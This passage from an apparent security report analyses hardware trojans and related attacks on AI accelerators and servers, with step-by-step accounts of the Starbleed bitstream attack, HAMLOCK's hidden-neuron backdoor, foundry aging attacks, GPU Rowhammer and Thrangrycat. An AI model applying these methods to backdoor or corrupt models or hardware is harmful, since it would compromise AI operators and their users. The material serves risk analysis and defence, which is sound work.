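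At CMS, mostly insiders have the access needed to insert a trojan, because the experiment designs and loads its own circuits. An altered copy of hls4ml could insert the same kind of trojan that Ahmed and colleagues put into FINN. Anyone can read the original hls4ml code, but that doesn't show which copy an engineer used. In *DevOps for FPGA 101*, a talk at a CERN forum for FPGA developers, the consultant Matteo Vit said one reason to adopt better build practices is that teams can release bitstreams built from the wrong source tree. A team with that problem would struggle to tell a trojan from an ordinary mix-up.

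CMS's software emulator of the trigger is a good defense because physicists can run recorded collisions through it and compare its decisions with those of the hardware. The comparison wouldn't reveal a trojan added to source code that the emulator also used.

Fewer people have access to a trading system, but they have a stronger motive to abuse it. Myrtle.ai supplies VOLLO to several firms, so a dishonest employee there could affect more than one. A firm's own hardware engineers could alter the rest of the circuit. Firms can replay past market data and compare the FPGA's outputs with those of software, but this tests only patterns that have already occurred. The network reads public orders, so an attacker who can trade on the same exchange could trigger the trojan from outside the firm's building by placing a series of orders with unusual sizes. An outsider couldn't do the same at CMS, because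 they can't choose which collisions reach CMS's trigger system.

For a car, the attacker could be at the carmaker, a supplier, a workshop or the update service. Subaru does not appear to have said publicly who compiles or signs EyeSight's bitstream. Japan and the European Union apply United Nations rules that require carmakers to manage cybersecurity and protect software updates. These rules make unsigned updates less likely but don't require anyone to search a supplier's circuit for trojans.

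### What encryption and signatures protect

Bitstream encryption stops people without the key from reading the circuit. Authentication stops the FPGA from accepting a bitstream that someone has altered or that comes from the wrong source. Altera says encryption on its Agilex 5 chips guards against cloning and reverse engineering, while authentication helps ensure the bitstream's origin and integrity.

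One common way to authenticate a bitstream is with a digital signature. The developer computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key. The FPGA computes the hash again and verifies the signature with the matching public key. That key is trusted because the manufacturer or owner has fixed it, or its hash, in the chip. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches.

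A signature identifies who released a bitstream but doesn't show that the circuit is free of trojans. If a compiler inserts a trojan before the developer signs the file, the FPGA will still accept the file. *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (2026) deals with cloud designs that combine parts from several vendors. Knowing which vendor supplied each part would help an investigator trace a trojan afterward but would not stop a dishonest vendor from inserting one.

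Encryption can help hide a trojan. A buyer who can't decrypt a bitstream can't search it for malicious circuitry and has to rely on the vendor or on tests of the finished product.

### Starbleed

*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar, 2020) describes Starbleed, an attack on 7-series FPGAs from Xilinx, now part of AMD. Starbleed broke both the encryption and the authentication of the bitstream, and it also worked on the older Virtex-6.

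The chips decrypt a bitstream in blocks, using AES in a mode called CBC. If Cᵢ is an encrypted block, D is decryption with the secret key and Pᵢ is the readable result, then

Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

An attacker can therefore change a readable block without knowing the key. If D(Cᵢ) is 1001 and the previous encrypted block is 0011, the readable block is 1010. Changing the previous encrypted block to 0111 makes the readable block 1110. The change also scrambles the previous block's contents, but the attacker can choose a place where that does no harm. Bitstreams begin with predictable commands, so the attacker knows which bits to flip.

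The attack turns the FPGA into a tool for decrypting its own bitstream:

1. The attacker alters a command so that the chip writes 32 bits of the decrypted file into a register that normally holds the address of the next bitstream.
2. The chip reaches the end of the file, finds that the authentication code is wrong and resets.
3. The register keeps its contents, because its job is to tell the chip what to load after a reset.
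4. The attacker loads a short unencrypted bitstream that reads the register, then repeats the process for the next 32 bits.

The attack works because the chip executes commands in the bitstream file before authenticating it. It can recover a 50-megabit bitstream, which has about 1.6 million 32-bit pieces, in hours.

The key for the authentication code is inside the encrypted bitstream, so the attacker gets it too. To forge a block, the attacker picks any value for Cᵢ, uses the chip to find D(Cᵢ), and sets Cᵢ₋₁ to D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is the content the attacker wants. Working backward in this way, the attacker can produce a complete encrypted bitstream that contains a trojan and has a valid authentication code.

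Xilinx could not fix existing chips, because the decryption circuit is part of the silicon. It argued that the only proven attack needed close physical access, which exposes a system to many other attacks. The researchers replied that remote access could be enough if another chip on the board controls the FPGA's configuration port. The risk therefore depends on how the board connects that port. Owners of the older chips can restrict access to the port or replace the FPGA.

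CMS ran its anomaly detectors on Virtex-7 chips, which belong to the 7 series. Bitstream encryption would not have protected these chips from someone who could reach their configuration ports, though CMS may have had little reason to use encryption because it is an open scientific collaboration.

### Later attacks and fixes

Xilinx's newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips use a different encryption mode and can require an RSA signature, so Starbleed does not work on them. In 2024, *JustSTART* (Ender, Moradi, Paar and others) described a way around that signature. The researchers found it by sending the chip's configuration circuit many malformed bitstreams and watching for unexpected behavior. This flaw is also in the silicon, but the paper describes security settings that prevent the attack.

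The FPGAs that AWS and Azure rent out are UltraScale+ chips. A customer would need direct access to the configuration circuit to use *JustSTART*, but the cloud providers load images on customers' behalf. AWS also bans ICAP and similar blocks, which could otherwise give a customer's design access to that circuit.

The Zynq UltraScale+ in EyeSight starts differently, because a built-in processor checks and loads the bitstream. In 2019, the security company F-Secure found that one of the chip's start-up modes encrypts the software but doesn't authenticate important header information. An attacker who could alter the start-up memory might be able to run their own code. Xilinx advised customers to use the mode that requires signatures. It is unclear which mode Subaru uses.

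### The ProASIC3 dispute

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods claimed to have found a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA that its maker, Actel, sold for military and other uses. *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* describes how they extracted a secret key by measuring tiny changes in the chip's power use. The key unlocked undocumented functions in the chip's test port. According to the researchers, an attacker with the key could read the protected configuration, change it or permanently disable the chip.

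The researchers attributed the backdoor to Actel's own design. Early news reports suggested that China had planted it, but the paper did not establish this. Robert Graham of Errata Security argued that the backdoor was probably a leftover debugging function, since many chips have hidden test commands. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied that it had designed a way around customers' security. It said that the test functions were disabled in shipped chips and that using them on a programmed chip required the customer's passcode.

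The dispute is partly about whether the ProASIC3 feature was put there as a backdoor, which the researchers' measurements couldn't show. It would give an attacker the same access if it were a forgotten test function. But in either case it isn't a trojan that changes a circuit's answers by itself, and nobody has publicly shown that an attacker used it outside a laboratory.

### Known incidents

Confirmed cases of tampering or fraud show that attackers can reach parts of the supply chain. A US Senate committee reported in 2012 that used Xilinx FPGAs, sold as new, had ended up in the ice-detection system of a Navy patrol aircraft. The supplier's apparent motive was money, and the committee reported no malicious circuitry. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA intercepted equipment during shipment, but none of these interceptions is known to have involved an altered FPGA bitstream.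 Researchers showed in 2019 that they could change the FPGA that guards the start-up of Cisco routers, but there is no public evidence that attackers did so.

The lack of confirmed trojans is better evidence against widespread attacks than against rare ones. Suppose each trojan in service had a 1% chance of being found and made public, independently of the others. The chance of hearing about none of n trojans would be 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 trojans, 37% for 100 and under 1% for 500. If each trojan's chance of discovery were 0.1%, the chance of hearing about none of 500 would still be 61%.

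The chance that someone would discover a trojan is unknown but seems low, because many owners can't read the bitstreams they run and can easily blame a single wrong answer on the model or a random hardware error. Anyone who finds a trojan may also keep it secret. But many owners would have a chance to notice a trojan in a popular IP core, and one public discovery would lead others to check their own devices.

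## Whether the FPGA results carry over to GPUs and custom chips

The FPGA experiments are good evidence that a trojan's circuitry would work in a similar custom chip, but weak evidence that an attacker could get it into one. We can infer even less from them about GPUs, which handle weights differently. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment with a trojan in a GPU, in a finished chip like Google's TPU, or in hardware running a full-size language model. One of the newest studies, by Ahmed and colleagues, used a small FPGA board.

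### The argument from shared structures

Warnecke and colleagues argue that their traffic-sign trojan would carry over to custom chips. Their argument comes down to three steps:

1. Other accelerators have the same basic structures as the Vitis AI DPU, including a unit that loads weights and an array of multipliers.
2. The trojan needs only those structures.
3. An attacker could therefore build it into a chip whose circuits are fixed.

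The TPU has structures similar to those in the Vitis AI DPU. The DPU's loading unit copies weights from outside memory in 16-byte lines. When the trojan detects a target address, it steps through a row of stored bits, one for each incoming line. If the bit is 1, a switch replaces the line with the trojan's own; otherwise the line passes through. The same circuit could work in any accelerator whose compiler decides in advance where the weights will be. The TPU, which multiplies in a systolic array (a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbors), works in roughly this way.

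The FPGA results carry over less well to GPUs. GPUs also contain arrays of multipliers, but their weights travel through the same caches and memory controllers as all other data. A weight's address can change each time the software starts, so a trojan would need another way to recognize it. The memory trojan that Hu and colleagues simulated could recognize a new picture from the pattern of reads and writes, but picking out 30 particular weights would be harder.

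Besides a loader and multipliers, the trojan needs a way to receive the replacement weights and their addresses, which nobody knows when the chip is made. On the FPGA, the researchers sent them in a bitstream. They accept that a trojan in a custom chip would have to be programmed some other way, but they did not build the necessary interface. A circuit could detect a secret sequence in the incoming data and store whatever follows, but this would add circuitry that a reviewer might find, and nobody has tested it with this trojan. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a fixed chip could carry the trojan if the attacker also built in a hidden way to program it.

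### HAMLOCK's answer

*HAMLOCK* gets around the missing interface by putting the changeable half of the attack in the model file.

In the simplest version, the attacker alters one neuron in the network's first layer. They set its weights to zero everywhere except in a 3-by-3-pixel square, and adjust the weights inside the square so that the neuron responds strongly to one pattern. On ordinary hardware, the altered model still classifies images correctly, even images with the pattern.

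The other half is a pair of small circuits in the chip. One monitors the neuron's output, and the other, the payload, changes the score of the attacker's chosen class. In this version, the monitoring circuit reads only the output's sign bit. A second version uses three neurons in different layers and checks their exponents, the 8 bits that set a number's scale, against thresholds. Suppose a neuron's output normally stays below 8, and the pattern raises it to 100. The stored exponent normally reaches at most 129, but for 100 it is 133, so a threshold of 131 separates the two cases. When all three neurons pass their thresholds, the payload adds to the exponent of the chosen class's score. Adding 3 multiplies the score by 8, turning 2.5 into 20.

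The tests covered LeNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 with four image datasets. The one-neuron version of the attack succeeded on every image with the pattern, and the three-neuron version on 93% to 100% of them. The altered models lost less than three percentage points of accuracy on normal images. Without the malicious circuits, the altered models assigned at most 0.6% of the images with the pattern to the attacker's class. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two tools for detecting tampering, flagged none of the altered models.

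The hardware figures come from commercial design software, which produced circuits for a custom chip with 45-nanometer features. The one-neuron trojan took up 71 square micrometers and the three-neuron trojan 100, whichever network the accelerator ran. On the smallest accelerator, the trojans took up at most 0.10% of the area and used at most 3.39% of the power. On a chip of 800 square millimeters, about the size of a large GPU, 100 square micrometers would be one eight-millionth of the area.

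These figures are the best evidence that such a trojan would fit in a fixed chip. But the researchers did not make a chip, and *HAMLOCK* excludes GPUs from its scope because its attack targets edge devices. The attack is also harder to carry out on an accelerator that runs many different models. Only some of the chip's processing units would contain the trojan, so the compiler would have to assign the altered neurons to those units. *HAMLOCK* assumes the attacker controls both the vendor's software and its hardware. If an AI developer wrote its own compiler, someone inside the chipmaker would not control that software.

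Unlike the weight-swapping trojan, *HAMLOCK* changes the model file, so a developer who kept a checksum of the original weights would notice. But someone who downloaded an already altered model would have no clean copy to compare it with.

### What changes when the circuit is fixed

A trigger and payload use the same logic on any type of chip. A counter made of twenty flip-flops counts to the same number in a GPU as in an FPGA. If the chip changes the weights after the software has checked them, the checksum will still match on either one.

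Inserting the trojan is harder than on an FPGA, because the attacker has to alter a GPU or custom chip before the factory makes it. The design is also harder to obtain. AMD gives its customers an encrypted copy of the Vitis AI DPU, while the full design of a GPU or TPU normally stays with the chipmaker, some of its suppliers and the foundry. But if one of them inserted a trojan, it would be in every chip made from that design. For Oracle's initial order from AMD, that would mean 50,000 GPUs.

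Mistakes would also be harder for an attacker to fix in a fixed chip. They can correct a faulty FPGA bitstream and compile it again in hours. If a trojan in a fixed chip slowed a signal too much or fired during factory tests, the attacker could not repair it and might have to wait for the next chip design. They could test the trojan beforehand in simulation or on an FPGA, but not on the finished chip. An owner who discovers a trojan in an FPGA's circuit can remove it by loading a clean file, but the owner of a fixed chip would have to replace the chip or find software that avoids the trigger.

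### Attacks that suit a foundry

A foundry has the complete layout of the custom chips it makes, so some attacks are easier on those chips than on an FPGA. Two studies describe attacks that add no circuitry.

*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses logic locking, a security measure against untrusted foundries. In logic locking, the designer makes part of the chip depend on a secret key, and a wrong key causes errors on certain inputs. In the attack, the foundry makes extra chips, searches for a wrong key whose errors mostly affect one class of image, and sells the chips with that key loaded. In the largest test, on an accelerator running the image network ResNeXt29, the key reduced accuracy on the chosen class by 74% and on the other classes by an average of 1.7%.

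A locked chip therefore has a key that an attacker can set after manufacture, although the key can only produce errors that the lock allows. The foundry in this scenario sells its chips on the gray market, so a company that bought directly from the chipmaker would be unlikely to receive one.

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that makes multipliers wear out early by swapping input wires on the adders inside them. The swap doesn't change an adder's sum, but it changes which transistors are on. One common type of transistor is on when its input is 0, and it slowly deteriorates while on. If an adder's three inputs are 1, 1 and 0, swapping the last two leaves the sum at 2, but a transistor that used to receive a 1 now receives a 0 and ages faster.

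The attacker looks for the slowest paths through a multiplier, because these have the least time to spare. For each adder on a path, a program tries all six ways to connect the inputs and keeps the one that slows the path most as the chip ages. The chip passes its factory tests because the arithmetic is still correct. Years later, some signals arrive too late for the clock and the multiplier produces wrong results.

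In simulations of four years' use, accuracy fell by an average of 51% for convolutional networks, 26% for graph networks and 14% for transformers. The researchers applied the attack to a systolic array, and their work is the closest published to a trojan in a TPU-like chip. But the attack has no trigger, so the attacker can't choose when the errors begin, and a data center might replace the chips before they do. An FPGA would also be a poor stand-in for testing this attack, because a bitstream can't change the wiring inside the fixed adders.

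### Finding a trojan in a fixed chip

An investigator can search for a trojan in an unencrypted bitstream by working out which circuits it forms. With a fixed chip, they have to photograph the layers one at a time with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit from the images. Either way, they then have to recognize malicious logic in a design they may not know. Warnecke and colleagues consider this impractical, and note that even a government could not examine every chip. An operator who had examined one FPGA bitstream could at least confirm that thousands of other devices had loaded the same file.

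Some defenses are designed for both FPGAs and custom chips. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) adds circuits that check the chip's results while it runs, using randomized codes so that an attacker can't easily predict which values will pass the check. In tests that emulated trojans on chips, the method detected 99.998% of those that did not require detailed knowledge of the design. It covers attacks during synthesis, layout and manufacture, but would probably not help if the trojan were already in the source code, because the checking circuits would treat the trojan's results as correct. *HAMLOCK* co-author Swarup Bhunia told Help Net Security that a defense could combine inspection of the finished silicon with monitoring of the model's internal behavior.

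Comparing the accelerator's answers with another machine's also works on any chip, but chips without trojans can give different answers. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) added up the squares of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01, on two Nvidia GPUs. The exact answer is 1. An A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905, because they added the numbers in different orders and rounded along the way.

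The researchers then used such differences to make a model give different answers on different GPUs. They adjusted an image classifier until its two highest scores for one chosen picture were almost equal, then reordered parts of the calculation and flipped a few bits in the weights until two GPUs classified the picture differently. With standard 32-bit numbers, this worked more than 94% of the time for nearly every pair of GPUs, on three types of network. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original accuracy.

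The GPUs were unmodified, so this is not a hardware trojan. But an owner would see one model file give two different answers to the same input on two chips, which a trojan might also cause. Such a disagreement would not show that either chip was malicious.

### From 30 weights to a trillion

Warnecke and colleagues altered 30 weights, or 0.069% of the roughly 43,500 in the last layer of their traffic-sign network. The same share of a model with a trillion weights would be 690 million weights. At 8 bits each, the replacements would fill 690 megabytes, about 28 times the on-chip memory of a large FPGA. The trojan would also have to store their addresses, and a circuit that large would be almost impossible to hide.

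However, this calculation assumes that an attacker must always change the same share of the weights, and the result depends heavily on that share. The table adds two other shares, one of them from the same paper's test on a face-recognition network. The 138 million figure is for the standard VGG-16. The researchers' version had smaller final layers, so the share of its weights that was changed would be higher.

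| Weights altered | Share | Same share of a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 43,500 in the last layer of VGG-16 | 0.069% | 690 million |
| 30 of 138 million in all of a standard VGG-16 | 0.00002% | About 220,000 |
| 5 of 10.6 million in the last layer of the face network | 0.00005% | About 470,000 |

The face network's last layer was about 240 times as large as the traffic-sign network's, yet the attack on it needed slightly fewer changes. The traffic-sign attack needed seven before conversion to 8 bits, with a pattern of similar relative size. The researchers tested the face network only in software. Larger layers did not always make the attack so easy. With a smaller pattern, VGG-16 needed 80 changes, while three networks with last layers about four times as large needed between 499 and 654. The number of changes seems to depend more on the pattern and the network than on a fixed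 share of the weights.

In *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Frman, Moulood and colleagues (2026) also found that changing a few well-chosen weights can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Their trojan alters only the five to seven weights that affect the network's error most. Across two network designs and four datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 26.7% when the trojan set those weights to zero and 48.1% when it reversed their signs.

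This trojan triggers with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, which is low enough that a short test could miss it. If the same probability applied to each token on a busy language-model server, a chip producing 1,000 tokens a second would trigger the trojan every 100 seconds on average. An attacker would therefore need a rarer trigger for a large server than for a small device, which would trigger the trojan much less often.

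### Single weights in language models

Changing a single weight can ruin a language model. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment on LLaMA2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. The researchers changed one weight in a part of the network that rescales the values passing through it. When they multiplied the weight by four, the model's answers became nonsense. Multiplying it by ten raised the model's perplexity to 4,363, meaning it was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 4,363 equally likely ones.

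Most weights matter much less. Changing randomly chosen weights of the same type, or the weight at the same position in the first layer, had little effect. An attacker would have to find the right weight, but a circuit that multiplied it by four would be tiny. In floating-point formats, the circuit would only have to add 2 to the exponent.

But breaking a model is much easier than controlling it. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained only the largest of these influential weights in two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, and left the other weights unchanged. Before the training, the models scored 61% and 73% on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25%. Afterward, both scored about 25%, whether the researchers had trained 100 weights or 8,192. The weights had adapted to the training examples, but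 the models could no longer answer new questions.

That experiment suggests that an attacker can't count on steering a language model through its most influential weights alone, although it did not test a backdoor, which needs to change the model's behavior only in certain cases. A trojan that makes a model produce nonsense could cause an outage, but operators would soon notice. There is much less evidence that a trojan could make a large model give a particular false answer, while otherwise working normally, by changing a few dozen weights.

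### Large models are moving targets

A frontier model runs on several chips at once, which makes particular weights harder to target. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 1,000 gigabytes, so the model needs at least eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. In one common arrangement, every chip holds a slice of each layer. The slices may be stored at the same addresses on all eight chips but contain different weights. If the attacker loaded the same list of 30 addresses into every chip, the trojans would replace 240 weights, 210 of them the wrong ones. Each chip would need its own list, and the lists would stop working if the operator divided the model differently.

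Developers also replace their models often. Warnecke and colleagues retrained three networks for 20 passes through new data to test whether their backdoors would survive a small update. The backdoors still worked 79% to 92% of the time, depending on the network and the method. But an entirely new model would have different weights in different places, so the attacker would have to copy it, calculate new replacement weights and load them into the chips again.

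Copying the model is a serious obstacle for an attacker if the developer keeps the weights secret. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* describes how someone with physical access to a GPU can reconstruct the model by reading the unencrypted traffic between the GPU and the host computer. An attacker who did this to a frontier model might value the stolen weights more than the chance to corrupt them.

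### Bit flips in GPU memory

Attackers can already corrupt data in unmodified GPUs. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charges in neighboring rows and flip some bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on Nvidia's A6000, a workstation GPU also available in the cloud, and used the flipped bits to make machine learning models less accurate. The attack was difficult because GPU memory refreshes its charges at least every 32 milliseconds, which leaves little time to disturb them.

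Flipping one bit can change a weight enormously. In the 16-bit BF16 format, 0.5 has the exponent 01111110, and changing the first of those bits to 1 turns the weight into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit whole number is less vulnerable, because flipping its highest bit changes it by only 128 steps. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) develops a way to calculate which bits of a language model's weights are most sensitive to flips.

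These are faults rather than trojans, because nobody has altered the GPU's circuits. They show that changing data inside a GPU can damage a model whose file is intact, which supports part of the argument that the FPGA results carry over to GPUs. They are not evidence that an attacker could insert a malicious circuit.

Warnecke and colleagues dismissed Rowhammer as unreliable, citing work in which a single bit flip could take days. It has since become more practical on GPUs. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks. It also found that GPUs are not secure even with Nvidia's main recommended defense, error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair small errors. These attacks target GDDR memory, while the GPUs in the largest AI clusters use HBM, so the results may not apply to them directly. The attacker also has to run a program on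 the GPU, which is difficult if a developer keeps whole machines for its own work.

*CacheTrap* (2025) attacks language models by flipping bits in the key-value cache, where the model stores its record of the conversation. The attack requires no knowledge of the weights or training data. A hardware trojan that altered this cache might keep working after the developer replaced the weights, but nobody appears to have built one. An attacker who can already run programs on the GPU would also find it far easier to flip bits than to get a malicious circuit through the design and manufacture of a chip.

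## FPGAs inside GPU servers

GPU servers contain small FPGAs that turn on the power in the right order, watch for faults and sometimes check the firmware before the server starts. These FPGAs don't run neural networks. Some cloud servers, mainly Microsoft's, also have larger FPGAs in the cards that carry network and storage traffic.

A trojan in one of these chips could stop a server, let malicious firmware run or expose unencrypted data. Researchers demonstrated a similar attack in 2019, when they defeated the start-up protection of a Cisco router by altering the bitstream of the FPGA that enforced it. An attacker would struggle to use such a trojan to make a model misread a chosen input, which is what most trojans in neural network accelerators do.

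### What companion FPGAs do

A companion FPGA starts before the server's processor and GPUs and shuts down after them. Lattice Semiconductor's *A Layered Approach to AI Datacenter Control Plane Architecture* (2026) calls this layer "first-on, last-off". A typical start has four steps:

1. The FPGA loads its bitstream from flash memory, usually within milliseconds.
2. It turns on the supply voltages one at a time and waits for each to settle, because the wrong order can damage a chip.
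3. If the FPGA is also the server's root of trust (the component that all later security checks rely on), it verifies the digital signature on the start-up firmware.
4. It releases the processor from reset, and the processor runs the firmware.

The FPGA keeps working after that. Lattice Semiconductor (2026) describes FPGAs in server and rack controllers that collect sensor readings, respond to faults and translate between different components' protocols. Some monitor the liquid cooling for leaks. The FPGAs work alongside the baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to control a server remotely.

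### How many there are

Nvidia's GB200 compute tray, a server with four GPUs, contains two FPGAs and five CPLDs, according to the company's firmware documents (NVIDIA, 2025). CPLDs are simpler programmable chips that often do similar jobs. A full rack has 72 GPUs in 18 of these trays, which together contain 36 FPGAs and 90 CPLDs. Each of the switch trays that connect the GPUs adds at least one FPGA and four CPLDs.

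For the older eight-GPU servers, NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* similarly lists an FPGA in the tray that holds the GPUs, and CPLDs on two other boards. The newer GB300 also has an FPGA, according to its NVIDIA release notes. None of these lists describes what the FPGAs do, but their firmware comes in the same packages as the management controllers' firmware, which suggests that they do control work rather than computation.

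Lattice Semiconductor, which specializes in small FPGAs, has given investors much broader figures. Its chief executive, Ford Tamer, said in February 2026 that the average server had contained about 1.5 Lattice FPGAs in 2024 and 2.5 in 2025, and would pass three in 2026. He also said manufacturers had chosen Lattice chips for designs with "all of the GPUs as well as the AI accelerators", and named Nvidia's chips, Google's TPU and the chips of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. The transcript is in MarketBeat's *Lattice Semiconductor Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). *What Lattice Semiconductor (LSCC) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026) reports that by November the average started "with a four".

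These are the vendor's own figures, but they are compatible with its revenue. Lattice puts the market at 20 million servers in 2026, or five million a quarter. With four FPGAs per server at about $4 per FPGA, that would bring in $80 million a quarter. *Lattice Semiconductor Q2 FY 2026* (Burke, 2026) gives $126 million for the company's computing and communications business in the second quarter, and Sanders reports that it grew by 36% in the third, to about $171 million. That business also includes networking equipment, so its revenue doesn't prove the vendor's figures.

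The claim about all the major AI chips is harder to check, because Nvidia's lists don't name the FPGAs' manufacturer. Some certainly come from other companies. Supermicro's *G1SMH-G*, a board for Nvidia's GH200, has an Intel Cyclone 10 GX. General-purpose servers such as Dell's also have companion FPGAs, and the company's *PowerEdge* support page covers their CPLD and FPGA firmware.

Lattice expects AI servers to make up 40% of the 25 million servers shipped in 2027. If each of those ten million AI servers had only the average number of Lattice chips, about four, together they would contain about 40 million. By comparison, 2,720 FPGAs run language models in Oracle's Atlas servers.

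### Lattice's purchase of AMI

On 27 July 2026, Lattice completed its purchase of AMI, which writes server firmware (AMI, 2026). The price was $1.65 billion. Burke estimates that about 60% of AMI's business is boot firmware, which starts the main processor, and 40% is software for managing infrastructure. Lattice now supplies both an FPGA that can check a server's firmware and, in many cases, the firmware it checks.

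AMI's *NVIDIA® GPGPU Accelerator Pack* (2024) describes an add-on for BMC firmware that can monitor the FPGA on an Nvidia GPU board and load new firmware into it. The add-on supports the GB200, GB300 and HGX B300, and can also limit a GPU's power or disable the GPU. One update route goes through a separate root-of-trust chip attached to the FPGA. Another goes through the flash memory, and AMI doesn't specify which checks apply there.

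Before Lattice bought AMI, an attacker would have had to compromise two suppliers to alter both a Lattice FPGA and the AMI firmware it checked. Compromising one may now be enough, depending on how Lattice runs the combined company. AMI remains a separate business unit and has promised to keep supporting other companies' chips. Server makers also often build and sign their own versions of AMI's firmware. Lattice does not appear to have said publicly whether the two businesses share build systems or signing keys.

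The purchase could also improve security. Lattice says that closer cooperation between the layers reduces the risk of integration problems, and a supplier that understands both layers could fix a flaw in the connection between them sooner. Lattice has also started the *Secure Control and Management Plane Initiative* with Microsoft, AMD, Intel, Arm and others, so one company won't entirely control the design of this layer.

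The combined products are at an early stage. Sanders reports that tens of customers are testing one called "security retrofit" and that the first should put it into production by the end of 2026. Lattice also promotes its FPGAs as a way to add newer cryptography to a server without redesigning its fixed chips. If customers do this, more companion FPGAs will go from switching on the power to deciding which firmware can run, and a trojan in them would be more useful to an attacker.

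AMI's past problems suggest that attacking firmware is still easier than altering a circuit. In 2024, the security company Binarly found that hundreds of products relied on an AMI test key labeled "DO NOT TRUST", whose secret half had leaked. Anyone with that half could get malicious start-up software past the check meant to block it. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in AMI's BMC software that let them in without a password.

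### Azure's network and storage cards

The FPGAs that Microsoft put between its servers and the network in the Catapult project are the basis of Azure's SmartNIC, a network card that applies the cloud's rules in hardware. Suppose a customer's virtual machine at the private address 10.0.0.4 sends data to another at 10.0.0.5. Those addresses mean nothing on Microsoft's physical network, so the card has to translate them:

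1. The virtual machine passes the packet straight to the network card, without going through the server's own operating system.
2. The FPGA reads the packet's addresses, ports and protocol and looks for a matching entry in a table.
3. The first packet of a connection has no entry, so the FPGA sends it to software on the server. The software applies the customer's firewall rules, finds the physical server that hosts 10.0.0.5 and adds an entry to the table.
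4. For every later packet, the FPGA finds the entry, adds an outer address for the physical server and sends the packet on.
5. The card at the other end removes the outer address and delivers the packet.

The FPGA therefore handles every packet of the connection, while the server's processor handles only the first few. Azure Boost extends this approach to storage. A disk elsewhere in the data center appears as a local drive in the virtual machine, and the Boost hardware, which has also used FPGAs, turns each read or write into network traffic.

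It is less clear which of Azure's GPU machines have an FPGA in this position. SmartNIC was built to provide accelerated networking, which Microsoft offers on its ND H100 v5 machines, each with eight H100 GPUs. But Azure has used more than one kind of card for this feature, and Microsoft does not appear to have published which card each GPU machine contains.

Even where an FPGA is present, it probably handles only part of the traffic. GPUs on different ND H100 v5 machines exchange data, including the results they constantly share during training, over a separate InfiniBand network. That network uses Nvidia cards with fixed chips rather than FPGAs. The Azure card would carry users' requests, training data and model files.

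### Fixed chips are taking over the network path

Most large clouds do this work with data processing units instead of FPGAs. These units combine processor cores with fixed circuits for networking, storage and encryption. Amazon has its own Nitro cards, and Google developed a similar chip with Intel. Nvidia sells a data processing unit called BlueField. Nvidia's GB200 guide includes firmware for BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7 network cards but none for an FPGA network card.

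Microsoft is moving in the same direction with the Azure Boost DPU, its first in-house data processing unit, announced in November 2024. The company said it expected servers with the chip to run storage work four times as fast on a third of the power. The number of Azure GPU servers that have the new chip is unknown. Older servers can stay in service for many years, so Azure will probably have FPGAs in its network path for some time.

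Companion FPGAs show the opposite trend, if Lattice's figures are right. A power sequencer doesn't need the speed of a custom chip, and a $4 FPGA lets a server maker change the board's behavior late in the design. ASPEED, a leading maker of BMCs, has even announced a chip package that combines one of its smaller management controllers with a Lattice FPGA.

### Thrangrycat

The best real example of how a companion FPGA can be attacked is Thrangrycat, a flaw in Cisco's Trust Anchor module that the security company Red Balloon disclosed in May 2019. Cisco used the module in many of its routers, switches and firewalls to stop them from running altered software.

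In the router that Red Balloon studied, the module was a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA. It supplied the processor's first instructions, which verified the next piece of software. If the check failed, the FPGA reset the processor. But the check depended on the bitstream that the FPGA loaded from a flash memory chip. This bitstream was neither encrypted nor signed, and anyone with full control of the router's operating system could rewrite it.

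The researchers found the configuration bits that controlled the FPGA's input and output pins, and changed them so that the FPGA could no longer reset the processor. They didn't have to understand the whole circuit to do this. The router would then run altered software even if the check failed. They could also block later attempts to repair the bitstream.

An attacker could do all this remotely by using a second flaw that Red Balloon found in the router's web interface, which gave full control to someone who already had an administrator's password. Cisco said it knew of no malicious use of either flaw. It released fixes, but many devices needed reprogramming on site, and a failed attempt could leave the device unusable.

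Unlike the accelerator trojans, Thrangrycat has no trigger and adds almost nothing to the circuit, because the attack only had to disable one safeguard.

Nvidia's GB200 has more protection than the Cisco router had. Its firmware packages are signed, and each FPGA in the compute tray has an external root of trust, a separate chip that protects its firmware. For the GB300, Nvidia also publishes a file of reference measurements that owners can use to check that the firmware matches the official release. The same attack should therefore fail against those FPGAs unless the attacker also finds a flaw in the root-of-trust chip. The GB200 list shows no such chips for the five CPLDs, though they may be protected in another way.

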